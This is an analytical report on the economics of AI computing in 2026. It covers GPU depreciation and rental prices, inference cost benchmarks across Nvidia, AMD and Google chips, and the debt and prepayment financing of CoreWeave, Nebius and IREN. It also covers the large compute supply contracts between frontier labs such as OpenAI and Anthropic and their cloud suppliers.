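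Burry's side has a good argument from chip design. A GPU may run for many years, but its owner should switch it off once the rent no longer covers the running costs. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis data to claim that the GB300 can process text at up to 35 times lower cost than the H100's generation in some fast-response work. If buyers could get as many GB300s as they wanted, the rent on an H100 for that work would have to fall 35-fold, from $2.74 an hour to about 8 cents, which might not cover the electricity. That is the most favorable comparison for the GB300, and the H100 would be worth more for other work.

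Prices so far have fit each argument at different times. Rents fell in 2025 while supply was improving, as Burry's argument would predict, and rose in 2026 when demand exceeded supply. Sarı found that between October 2024 and November 2026, the typical on-demand price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for GPUs from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. So chips three to six years old held their value in a severe shortage, while the oldest lost about 40% of their value despite the shortage.

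Resale value reduces an owner's loss if GPUs are retired early. At 10% interest and 80% utilisation, an hour on IREN's GPUs costs $4.90 if they are worthless after three years, but $3.59 if the owner can then sell them for 40% of their original price. The second figure is close to the $3.40 for five full years of use. An owner who expects to keep finding work for old chips can plan on five years, but should check that the purchase still makes sense at three. Lenders who accept GPUs as security face the same uncertainty about how long the chips will keep their value.

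### Why a cheap hour can be expensive work

To compare costs, a buyer needs to know both a chip's hourly price and how much work the chip does in an hour. For a model that answers requests, the cost of a million tokens is the hourly price divided by the number of tokens, in millions, that the chip processes in an hour.

Cost per token also depends on how fast the server answers each user. A chip can serve many users at once, slowly and at a low cost per token, or a few users quickly at a much higher cost per token. Cost comparisons are fair only at the same speed per user.

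MLPerf, the best-known industry benchmark, measures speed without prices, and chip and server makers submit their own tuned results, so it does not settle which stack costs less. InferenceX, run by SemiAnalysis, is more useful. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes it as an open-source benchmark that runs continuously on hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis combines the speeds with its own estimates of what each chip costs to own. Those estimates come from a model it sells, so outsiders can check the speeds more easily than the costs.

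In September 2026 it published the first independent test of Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, against Nvidia's GPUs, using Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. At 20 tokens a second for each user, Nvidia's B200 processed 8,903 tokens a second, or 32 million an hour. It costs $1.73 an hour to own, so a million tokens cost 5.4 cents. The B300 was hardly faster but costs $2.26 an hour, so a million tokens cost 7.0 cents. The TPU was about 5% faster than either GPU and costs less to own, which brought the cost of a million tokens down to about 3.6 cents.

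*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts the cost at 18.1 cents on the TPU, 22.2 on the B200 and 27.6 on the B300 when each user gets 100 tokens a second. The TPU was still cheapest, but its advantage over the B200 had shrunk from a third to 19%.

Several conditions of the test favoured Google. Its engineers had chosen the model and spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for it. All the chips used 8-bit numbers, although Nvidia's can also use 4-bit numbers, which are faster but lose some quality. Ibarra and colleagues say Nvidia keeps its lead when its chips use 4-bit numbers. A rack of 72 GB300s also did about 30% more work per dollar than the TPU at medium response times. The rack used separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, a method Google's software for outside customers did not yet fully support.

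Most customers cannot buy at the price in the test, either, because it reflects what a large lab would pay to own TPUs. Google's own cost is about $1.03 an hour per TPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO*, and Anthropic pays an estimated $1.60 to rent one. At $1.60 an hour, a million tokens in the slower test would cost 4.7 cents, less than a hyperscaler's cost on its own B200s, so Anthropic gets part of Google's saving. A small company may get none of it. Spheron, a GPU cloud that competes with Google, points out that small customers have no public price.

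The firm Artificial Analysis got a very different result in an earlier test. It divided rental prices by speed on Llama 3.3, a smaller open-weight model, and found that a million tokens cost $1.06 on an H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on Google's previous TPU, according to Aigazine. Google's new chip is much better, but the newer result also uses ownership cost, which excludes the margin Google includes in its rental prices.

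AMD's results vary even more. SemiAnalysis estimates that AMD's MI355X costs $1.50 an hour to own, about a fifth less than Nvidia's GB200. But on GLM 5, a large open-weight model, SemiAnalysis found that a million tokens cost 34 cents on the MI355X and 5 cents on the GB200 at the same speed per user. Nvidia's rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links and can spread the model's many sub-networks across them while serving about 2,250 requests at once. The AMD machines served only about eight at that speed. The ratio is approximate because SemiAnalysis counts chips differently when some process prompts and others generate answers.

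This is easier to square with Signal65's finding that the same generation of AMD chips is competitive with the B200, because the B200 also comes in servers of eight. A company whose model fits in one server may save money with AMD. A company that serves a very large model to many users should test full racks, including AMD's newer Helios once the company can get one.

Software updates change these results quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* reports that in the autumn of 2026 the cost of running one DeepSeek model fell by 40% on the MI355X from its 12 October result and by 56% on the B300 from its 2 October result, with no change in the chips. A buyer who signs a three-year contract based on one benchmark may find that the chips' ranking has changed before the machines arrive.

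AWS charges $2.24 an hour to reserve an Amazon Trainium2 chip, well under half the price of an H100, and anyone can rent one. But the hourly price alone doesn't establish which chip costs less for the same work, because Trainium2 is a different chip with different software. It is also missing from SemiAnalysis' list of ownership costs. The low price is a good reason to test Trainium2, but customers have to run that test on their own models.

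### Where the cheapest choice changes

For most small users an integrated service will be cheapest, because the provider fills its machines with requests from thousands of customers. Nebius rents a server with eight B200s for $68 an hour. At the speeds in the Qwen test, it could process up to 256 million tokens an hour, or 27 cents per million tokens at full capacity. If a service charged $1 per million for the same model, renting would be cheaper only above 68 million tokens an hour, or 27% of capacity.

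If the translation agency handled 3 million tokens a day, it would be far below that level. The service would cost $3 a day, while the server would cost $1,632 a day if it ran around the clock. The service would still be much cheaper at ten times the assumed price. If the agency's clients also rule out a shared service, it could run a smaller model on a single H100 for eight hours a day, which costs $36 a day at Nebius.

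The next choice, between renting on demand and owning, depends on utilisation. Owning is cheaper once the chip works more than the yearly cost of ownership divided by the yearly cost of renting for every hour. Against Nebius's $9.50 an hour for a B300, which is the same GPU as in a GB300 system, the crossover points are:

| Owner | Chip lasts five years | Chip lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Large owner on IREN's terms, but paying 10% interest | 29% | 41% |
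| Small buyer in 2027 | 40% | 54% |

A research group that trains a model for two months a year uses its chips about 17% of the time, so it should rent. A company that runs a busy customer service all day may well use its chips more than 50% of the time, and should at least ask for a quote to buy. If the work can stop and restart, CoreWeave's interruptible price of $5.40 raises the usage above which a small buyer saves money by owning chips from 40% to 70%.

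Utilisation doesn't affect the comparison between owning a chip and reserving one, because the customer pays for idle hours either way. The median reserved price for a B300 is $5.02 an hour, or about $44,000 a year. Owning one costs the small buyer about $33,000 a year if the chip lasts five years and $45,000 if it lasts three. Owning saves a quarter in the first case and nothing in the second, so the buyer takes the risk that the chip won't last. Reserving is safer for a company that may need a different chip in two years, if it can find a provider with capacity to sell.

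At the largest scale, owning chips and keeping them busy is cheapest, and companies that can also design their chips save even more. Frontier labs can get part of that saving by signing contracts large enough to interest Google or Amazon. A mid-sized company cannot, and will usually do best by reserving or owning machines for its daily work, renting on demand for peaks, and using a service for small or irregular jobs.

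A national reserve is the hardest to justify on cost. If a ministry keeps GPUs for emergencies and uses them 10% of the time, each useful hour costs about $38 on the small buyer's terms, four times Nebius's on-demand price. The ministry can lower that by letting universities or agencies use the machines in normal times, as long as it can take them back in a crisis. At 40% utilisation, each useful hour costs about the same as renting, so keeping the reserve adds almost no cost.

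## Whether independent GPU clouds can stand on their own

A company that reserves GPUs for three years needs its provider to stay in business that long. Independent GPU clouds lack a hyperscaler's surplus cash, so they buy most of their machines with loans and customers' deposits. They can raise that money mainly because a few very large customers have signed long contracts.

### How a contract turns into a data centre

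A large deal usually starts with a take-or-pay contract, in which a customer agrees to pay for a fixed amount of capacity for several years, used or not. The provider takes the contract to lenders, who care mostly about the customer's finances because the customer's rent will repay the loan. They take the GPUs as further security. The provider then buys the machines, finds a site with power, installs everything and hands it over to the customer. Once the rent starts, the provider pays for electricity and staff, then its lenders, and keeps the rest.

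The provider can borrow through a subsidiary that owns only the contract and the machines, or the parent company can promise to repay the loan itself. That promise gives lenders "recourse" to the parent if the contract and the chips don't bring in enough to repay the loan. Without recourse, one bad deal won't necessarily bankrupt the whole company.

IREN's contract with Microsoft shows how far the income from a good deal can exceed loan payments. Microsoft pays about $1.94 billion a year for five years. Running costs take about 15% of that, which leaves $1.65 billion. If IREN repays its $3.6 billion loan at 6% in five equal yearly payments, each payment is about $855 million, so IREN has almost twice what it needs for its lenders each year. The remaining $800 million or so a year has to cover the $2.2 billion of equipment that the loan did not pay for, the buildings and any profit.

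If Microsoft left half of these machines idle, it would still owe the full rent. The contract gives less protection against a customer that cannot pay, which is a bigger risk with a lab that loses money than with Microsoft. A customer may also ask to start later. The provider could refuse, but it probably wants that customer's next contract. If it agrees, it may pay interest for months before any rent comes in.

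When a site opens late, the provider usually bears most of the cost. Interest on $3.6 billion at 6% is $18 million a month, and the GPUs lose value while they sit unused. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave had to lower its revenue forecast after a developer fell behind on a data centre for the company. The customer agreed to extend the contract, which kept its total value the same, but CoreWeave had to wait longer for the money.

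A fall in rents doesn't hurt a provider during a contract, because the customer has agreed to pay the old price. The provider is at risk if the contract ends before the loan is repaid. Suppose Microsoft had signed with IREN for only two years. When the contract ended, IREN would still owe about $2.3 billion and would need about $1.15 billion a year from new customers to cover running costs and loan payments. Its rent could fall 41%, from $2.91 to about $1.72 per GPU-hour, before it could no longer cover them. The lower rent is close to the price of a one-year H100 contract in October 2025, when the H100 was about three years old.

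### CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave, the largest of the independents by market share, had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 168% more than a year earlier. Its net interest expense was $846 million, or 23% of revenue, and it lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Before interest it made an operating profit of $207 million, its first after three quarterly losses, which covered about a quarter of the interest.

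Higher prices helped CoreWeave. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company's managers said they raised prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and that older GPUs rented for 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. The increase for older GPUs supports the view that old chips keep their value, at least during a shortage.

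How much of CoreWeave's growth came from higher prices can be roughly estimated from its accounts. The company had about 1 gigawatt of power in use at the end of March, 1.5 at the end of June and 1.7 at the end of September. If it added machines steadily, its average capacity grew by 28% from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue grew by 42%. Revenue per gigawatt therefore rose by about 11%. List prices rose far more, but presumably most customers were still paying rates they had agreed earlier. The 11% increase still added about $365 million in revenue, more than the whole operating profit. Without it, and with the same costs, CoreWeave would have made an operating loss of about $160 million.

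CoreWeave now depends heavily on customers who pay early. Its operations brought in $1.98 billion in cash in the quarter, but they would have used cash without a $2.13 billion increase in customers' payments for services not yet delivered. CoreWeave also spent $9.44 billion on equipment, which left a gap of $7.47 billion for lenders and investors to fill, up from $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $5.7 billion in the second.

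Most of that money has come from borrowing. CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September, at an average cost of 7.9%, and lenders had recourse to the company for $41.6 billion of it. Raising the rate on all this debt by one percentage point would add about $470 million a year in interest. For the fourth quarter, CoreWeave expects $1.05–1.15 billion in interest, more than the $747–847 million in adjusted operating income that its forecasts imply, even though that measure leaves out the expense of share-based pay.

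CoreWeave is still expanding fast. It plans $37–39 billion of capital spending in 2026, nearly three times the $13–13.3 billion it expects in revenue. Growth on this scale makes a loss hard to interpret, because the company starts paying interest on a site before the site earns revenue. CoreWeave could slow its expansion and let its earnings catch up with its debts, but it would then have fewer new contracts to show lenders.

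### Why lenders and shareholders became nervous

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October 2026 as investors worried about a possible AI bubble, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, also cites fears that rising interest rates had made capital much harder to raise. The yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds, the return a new buyer would demand, rose above 16%.

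A low share price makes raising money from shareholders expensive. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) put CoreWeave's market value at $22.4 billion on 10 November, less than half its debt. CoreWeave has a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares, about 6% of the company. At that value the programme would raise roughly $1.4 billion, less than a tenth of the $14.5 billion in capital spending CoreWeave reported for the third quarter.

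CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company does not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Instead, CoreWeave is arranging a loan backed by customer contracts. The yield discussed in early talks was 7% to 7.5%, about half that of its riskier bonds (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

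This difference is probably the clearest market measure of whether CoreWeave can stand on its own. CoreWeave would run the machines in either case, but lenders would accept about half the yield when they can rely on a customer's promise to pay. Part of the difference exists because lenders with a claim on a contract are paid before ordinary bondholders. The rest reflects doubts about CoreWeave's value without those contracts.

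CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers between November and January. At its average cost of debt, borrowing the same amount would cost about $710 million a year. CoreWeave may have passed some of this saving on to customers through lower prices, but it does not disclose this. More than $3 billion of the money relates to machines that are already running, so less than $6 billion will help pay for new ones.

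24/7 Wall St. points out that prepayments do not count as debt, but CoreWeave still owes the customers computing and has to deliver it on time. Prepayment also moves risk to customers, who may have to wait behind secured lenders to get their deposits back if the provider fails.

### How much of the backlog CoreWeave can deliver

CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned, reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from just over $55 billion a year earlier. At the third quarter's rate of revenue, CoreWeave would take about nine years to earn the new total.

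To earn it, CoreWeave has to open sites. It had more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract but just over 1.7 in use. In the third quarter it signed for more than 900 megawatts and switched on only about 200. It raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and spending, but left its year-end target for power in use at just over 1.85 gigawatts. Global Data Center Hub concludes that the better outlook came from prices and the mix of contracts, since CoreWeave did not expect to have more machines running than it had previously forecast.

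More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. CoreWeave would depend on local grid companies and permit offices, so these sites may take longer than the contracts suggest. They could still bring these countries large amounts of computing that their governments do not have to finance.

### What prepayment changes for Nebius

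Nebius has about a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue and has grown faster. It pays less interest but spends much more relative to its revenue.

| Third quarter of 2026, unless stated | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Growth in a year | 168% | 571% |
| Operating profit | $207 million | $50 million |
| Interest | $846 million | $113 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 11% |
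| Net loss | $709 million | $38 million |
| Revenue under contract, not yet earned | $132.5 billion | $38.7 billion |
| Planned capital spending, 2026 | $37–39 billion | $27 billion |
| Planned spending per dollar of 2026 revenue | about $2.90 | about $9 |

A one-off cost of $49.5 million for persuading holders of convertible notes to take shares reduced Nebius's results, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Nebius also reported $465.8 million of adjusted EBITDA, a common measure of profit that leaves out interest and equipment depreciation. Those are two of the largest costs for a company that borrows money to buy chips, so operating profit and the interest bill are more useful than adjusted EBITDA to a customer judging whether Nebius will last.

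Nebius has relied increasingly on customer prepayments. Contracts with prepayments made up more than 90% of the value of its third-quarter contracts, according to 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100% 2027年资本开支计划达400亿至450亿美元* (2026). ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports that, on contracts meeting certain criteria, prepayments covered more than 100% of equipment and building costs, up from 50–60% in the second quarter.

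Customers in such deals take on unusually high risk. Nebius's third-quarter contracts bring in more than $25 million a year per megawatt, and it estimates that contracts of one to three years earn back the investment in 19 months. These figures imply a cost of about $40 million per megawatt. A three-year contract would bring in $75 million per megawatt, so a customer who covered the whole cost in advance would pay more than half of its total rent before using the machines. If the customer then didn't renew, Nebius would have no loan to repay on those GPUs.

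The 100% figure may cover a fairly small part of the business. Nebius says customers have signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the start of July, but its revenue under contract rose by only $1.2 billion, to $38.7 billion, by the end of September. Adding back the revenue it earned in the quarter suggests about $2 billion of new contracts. The rest probably came in October and November, or does not yet count under accounting rules.

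For 2026, Nebius expects $10 billion in prepayments, or 37% of its planned spending. For 2027, it expects $17–20 billion in prepayments and plans to spend $40–45 billion. It says other sources will raise the covered share of 2027 spending to 75–85%. 东方财富网 lists loans backed by customers with strong credit ratings among these sources, and ServerNews also includes Nebius's own cash. Nebius would still have to find the remaining $6–11 billion, roughly, and it forecasts 2027 revenue of $12–13 billion.

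Sites can open late even when customers have prepaid. Some data-centre space that Nebius leases from other companies, including later stages of a project in New Jersey, will not be ready until the first half of 2027. The customers' contracts remain in force, but Nebius now expects 2026 revenue to be at the bottom of its $3.0–3.4 billion range. Its revenue through September was $1.96 billion, so reaching $3.0 billion requires a little over $1 billion in the fourth quarter, an annual rate of about $4.2 billion. In November 2025, Nebius forecast an annual rate of $7–9 billion by the end of 2026, according to Capital Brief. Late sites probably explain part of the shortfall.

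Nebius aims to break even before tax in the last quarter of 2027, assuming its computing equipment lasts five years. If all $27 billion of its 2026 spending went on such equipment, yearly depreciation would be $5.4 billion. A four-year life would raise that to $6.75 billion, or about $340 million more each quarter. Break-even therefore depends on how long chips last, which Burry and Huang dispute.

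### How few customers matter

Two customers account for much of Nebius's growth. In September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft, and two months later a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion. Together the contracts were worth $20.4 billion at signing, equal to more than half of the revenue Nebius had under contract a year later. The two companies' current share may be different, because Nebius has since earned some of that money and signed other deals, but losing either customer would clearly hurt. Microsoft and Meta are also building their own data centres.

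CoreWeave has gained customers, including some that are neither labs nor hyperscalers. In the second quarter it added the engineering-software company Bentley Systems, the machinery maker Caterpillar and the writing-software company Grammarly, according to 杨, in *CoreWeave大涨！Q2营收翻倍超预期，积压订单达1040亿美元*. It also expanded its work with Databricks, a data company, and Hudson River Trading, a financial firm. These names are encouraging, but they do not show how much each customer spends. 杨 also reports that CoreWeave won more than $25 billion of commitments at the start of the third quarter, compared with $28.5 billion of growth in its backlog over the whole quarter. Commitments that large in so short a time usually come from a few very large buyers.

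IREN, smaller than either, relies on a Microsoft contract to support its $3.6 billion loan. Its more recent customers make smaller prepayments than those in Nebius's best deals, but the prepayments roughly halve what IREN has to borrow for those customers' GPUs.

Regional clouds often lack a customer like Microsoft whose contract would help them borrow from a bank. A government could fill that role, since most states are less likely to default than most AI companies, but public contracts are small so far. Even if the European Commission spent the whole budget of its sovereign cloud tender on GPUs at the price Microsoft pays IREN, it would get about 1,300, compared with about 76,000 in Microsoft's contract. A regional provider with only public customers would need a rich parent company, as Scaleway has in the French telecoms group Iliad, or would have to grow slowly.

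### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and source of money

Nvidia is the main chip supplier to CoreWeave and Nebius, so it strongly influences what they pay and when they can deliver. It also owns shares in CoreWeave and may help pay for its next machines. According to Wheatley, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that most of the company's capital in 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia.

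Nvidia has a good reason to help independent GPU clouds, since it has been getting a smaller share of the hyperscalers' capital spending. CoreWeave and Nebius, unlike Google and Amazon, have no chips of their own to promote, so each data centre they open is likely to bring Nvidia a sale.

Demand is harder to judge when a chipmaker invests in a GPU cloud that buys its chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a cloud, which spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $1 billion in sales, and the cloud can use the machines to win a contract and borrow more. Both companies gain if the cloud finds customers, but if it doesn't, Nvidia loses both its investment and a customer. If Nvidia also rents machines from the cloud, the rent raises the cloud's revenue without any new outside demand. Analysts should therefore count Nvidia's payments separately from those of other customers.

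Nvidia's support could keep an independent cloud in business through a bad year. But Nvidia can support several competitors at once and doesn't need to save any particular one. It could also lose interest if hyperscalers went back to buying most of their chips from it, or if the independents bought more from AMD.

### Lasting competitors or overflow capacity

Dina quotes an analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". Sceptics see the independents as overflow capacity, which hyperscalers and labs rent because they cannot build fast enough. Gerut (2026) reports in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* that Intrator described CoreWeave's near-term capacity in August as "effectively sold out". AWS is short of capacity too. If new sites open and the shortage ends, the hyperscalers could let their outside contracts lapse. The independents would then have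 to rent out older chips and pay their debts in a falling market.

Optimists can point out that CoreWeave charged more than similar rivals even before the shortage of 2026. Intrator also expects the contracts CoreWeave signed in the second quarter to earn margins 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those from previous quarters. A company that only took the hyperscalers' overflow orders would have less reason to buy a software company such as Weights & Biases or to sign up Caterpillar as a customer.

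For now, the finances fit the overflow view better. The operating profit depended on a rise in revenue per gigawatt during a shortage, the cheapest loans depend on other companies' credit, and customers are paying for a growing part of the construction. CoreWeave and Nebius won't necessarily fail soon, because their long contracts should bring in money for years if they can open the sites, and both could cut their spending. But neither has yet shown that it can replace its largest customers at prices that cover its debts.

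A few figures would help to settle the question:

| Figure | Position in late 2026 | Evidence of a lasting competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit compared with interest | 24% at CoreWeave, 45% at Nebius | Above 100% for a full year after the shortage eases |
| Yield on unsecured bonds compared with contract-backed loans | About double at CoreWeave | A much smaller difference |
| Share of contracted revenue from the two or three largest customers | High at Nebius, to judge from its Microsoft and Meta deals | A steady fall while the total grows |
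| Prepayment on new contracts | More than 100% of costs on some Nebius deals | Buyers keep signing, and lenders keep lending, with smaller prepayments |
| Rent on renewed contracts | The first large contracts have years to run | High enough to cover running costs and any remaining debt |

The ratio of profit to interest will be the easiest measure to follow, because both companies publish the figures every quarter. It can mislead during a building boom, when interest outpaces rent, so it will be more informative once spending slows. Renewals would be the best evidence, but IREN's contract with Microsoft and Nebius's with Meta both run for five years and end around 2030. Nebius's newer contracts of one to three years will come up for renewal sooner, some in 2027.

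A smaller customer cannot wait that long to choose a provider. If its provider went bankrupt, the machines would probably keep running, because lenders need the rent. But an American bankruptcy court can let a company drop contracts that lose money, and a new owner may prefer a few large tenants to hundreds of small ones. The translation agency would lose little if it paid monthly and kept its model and data elsewhere. A hospital that had prepaid for three years could lose both its money and its service, so it should negotiate a smaller deposit, even at a higher hourly price.

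## Frontier labs as customers and competitors of the clouds

AWS, like the independent GPU clouds, relies on a few very large customers. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion that AWS had under contract at the end of September 2026. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, resells its models and offers models of its own. Most large contracts between labs and clouds involve some mix of these relationships.

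### Who supplies the labs

The table lists the largest supply contracts of four labs. Most of the OpenAI figures are totals the companies announced, which Tunguz added up in late 2025. The Anthropic figures are more precise because they come from the prospectus for its share listing.

| Lab | Supplier | Size | Term | Supplier's shares in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | $300 billion | Five years | None known |
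| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | No end date announced | 27% |
| OpenAI | AWS | $38 billion, later extended | Several years from November 2025 | Yes, through Amazon |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $22 billion | Several years | None known |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | More than $10 billion | Through 2028 | None known |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, with early exits | None known |
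| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Yes |
| Meta | CoreWeave | About $14 billion | To 2031 | None known |
| Meta | Nebius | About $3 billion | Five years | None known |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner | Own data centres | None | Full ownership |

Meta and xAI mainly use machines they bought themselves, though Meta also rents extra capacity. OpenAI has also ordered chips directly. Tunguz counts orders of $350 billion from Broadcom, $100 billion from Nvidia and $90 billion from AMD. Including the cloud deals, his total is $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035. Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips, will host its own machines for OpenAI to help it answer users faster, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026).

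The deal sizes in the table are not directly comparable because the terms differ. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. With Microsoft, it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Microsoft told investors in October that some GPUs it rents from other companies were arriving late. Anthropic expects to buy another $125–150 billion of TPU capacity from Google between 2028 and 2031.

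Anthropic's total obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) points out that about $214 billion of the total either depends on a supplier finding finance, sites or approvals, or falls under contracts that one side can end. The total is therefore a better guide to how much computing Anthropic hopes to use than to how much money the clouds will receive.

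### What a supplier gets besides rent

Labs want capacity before they can pay for it, and a supplier that takes on that risk usually asks for something besides rent, such as exclusivity. Exclusivity lets the cloud build ahead of the lab's needs with less risk, but the lab has to wait when that cloud runs short.

A right of first refusal is looser than exclusivity. Suppose Oracle offers a lab 1 gigawatt at a certain price. The lab can accept only if its existing cloud declines to match the offer. Oracle may still win business that the existing cloud doesn't want, but it has less reason to prepare a good offer when a rival can take the deal by matching it.

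Many suppliers buy shares in a lab, and the lab promises to spend money on their services. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, and Anthropic signed its $110 billion agreement with Amazon the same month. Suppliers can also offer labs their own shares. When OpenAI agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 10% of AMD, which works as a discount that grows if the order raises AMD's share price.

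Some suppliers build whole sites for one tenant. Oracle's contract with OpenAI covers about 4.5 gigawatts, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic has started a similar programme, Anthropic Direct, to depend less on clouds that compete with it. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing for $125.2 billion over five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of finance. Google and Amazon, two of the clouds Anthropic wants to depend on less, may provide up to $20 billion and $15 billion respectively.

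A site built for one tenant is hard to rent to anyone else, especially if it holds unusual chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would cover some of the best-protected lenders' losses if used TPUs sold for too little to repay them. CoreWeave's lenders face less of this risk if many other companies want second-hand Nvidia GPUs.

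### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI loosened

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. In January 2025 it exchanged that position for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up this right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. According to Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners*, this change let OpenAI spread its work across Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and its own Stargate sites.

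In early 2026, AWS became the only outside provider of a new OpenAI platform for AI agents. The deal was in tension with Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud, which was still in force. ABI Research's *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* noted at the time that Microsoft kept some exclusivity. In the same round, OpenAI committed to 3 gigawatts of capacity for inference and 2 gigawatts for training on Nvidia's newest systems.

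On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed the conflict by letting OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Azure still gets them first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need, according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling the models. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft keeps its 27% stake in OpenAI.

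OpenAI was free to sell its models on other clouds well before it could do without Microsoft as a supplier. In one set of OpenAI's accounts, payments to Microsoft made up close to half of $34 billion in costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The change is more complete for ordinary buyers. A bank that keeps its data on AWS, for example, can now use OpenAI's models there without an Azure account.

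### How labs became sellers

Anthropic sells Claude directly to developers and through the hyperscalers' clouds. A company that buys it through Amazon Bedrock deals with AWS. If it buys directly from Anthropic, some of the money may still reach Amazon as rent for computing, but Amazon loses the customer relationship and the chance to sell databases and storage alongside the model.

Anthropic is in Synergy's top ten because it sells access to models. Synergy counts generative AI services along with rented machines, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, so a lab can enter its ranking without renting out GPUs. Anthropic's 2% of a $168 billion market is about $3.4 billion, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in that quarter. Synergy evidently counts only about a fifth of Anthropic's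 sales. It probably leaves out subscriptions to the Claude apps, as it does office software, and may credit sales through Bedrock to Amazon.

SpaceX is the world's sixth-largest cloud provider mostly because it rents machines to Anthropic, its largest customer. Its 3% market share is about $5.0 billion, and Anthropic paid it about $5.03 billion in the quarter, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Synergy rounds its market shares, so SpaceX may also have sold several hundred million dollars of other cloud services.

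Engineers had trouble connecting Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, to the company's other sites because of communication delays and mismatched chips. That made it awkward for training xAI's model, Grok, and SpaceX rented it to Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Google then agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to 董 in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单*.

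SpaceX also rents capacity to Reflection AI, a smaller lab that agreed to pay it $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). By late November, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk had warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, and that renting out the machines might bring in more than developing new AI. A lab that expects to earn more from renting has a reason to stop competing at the frontier and rent out its compute instead.

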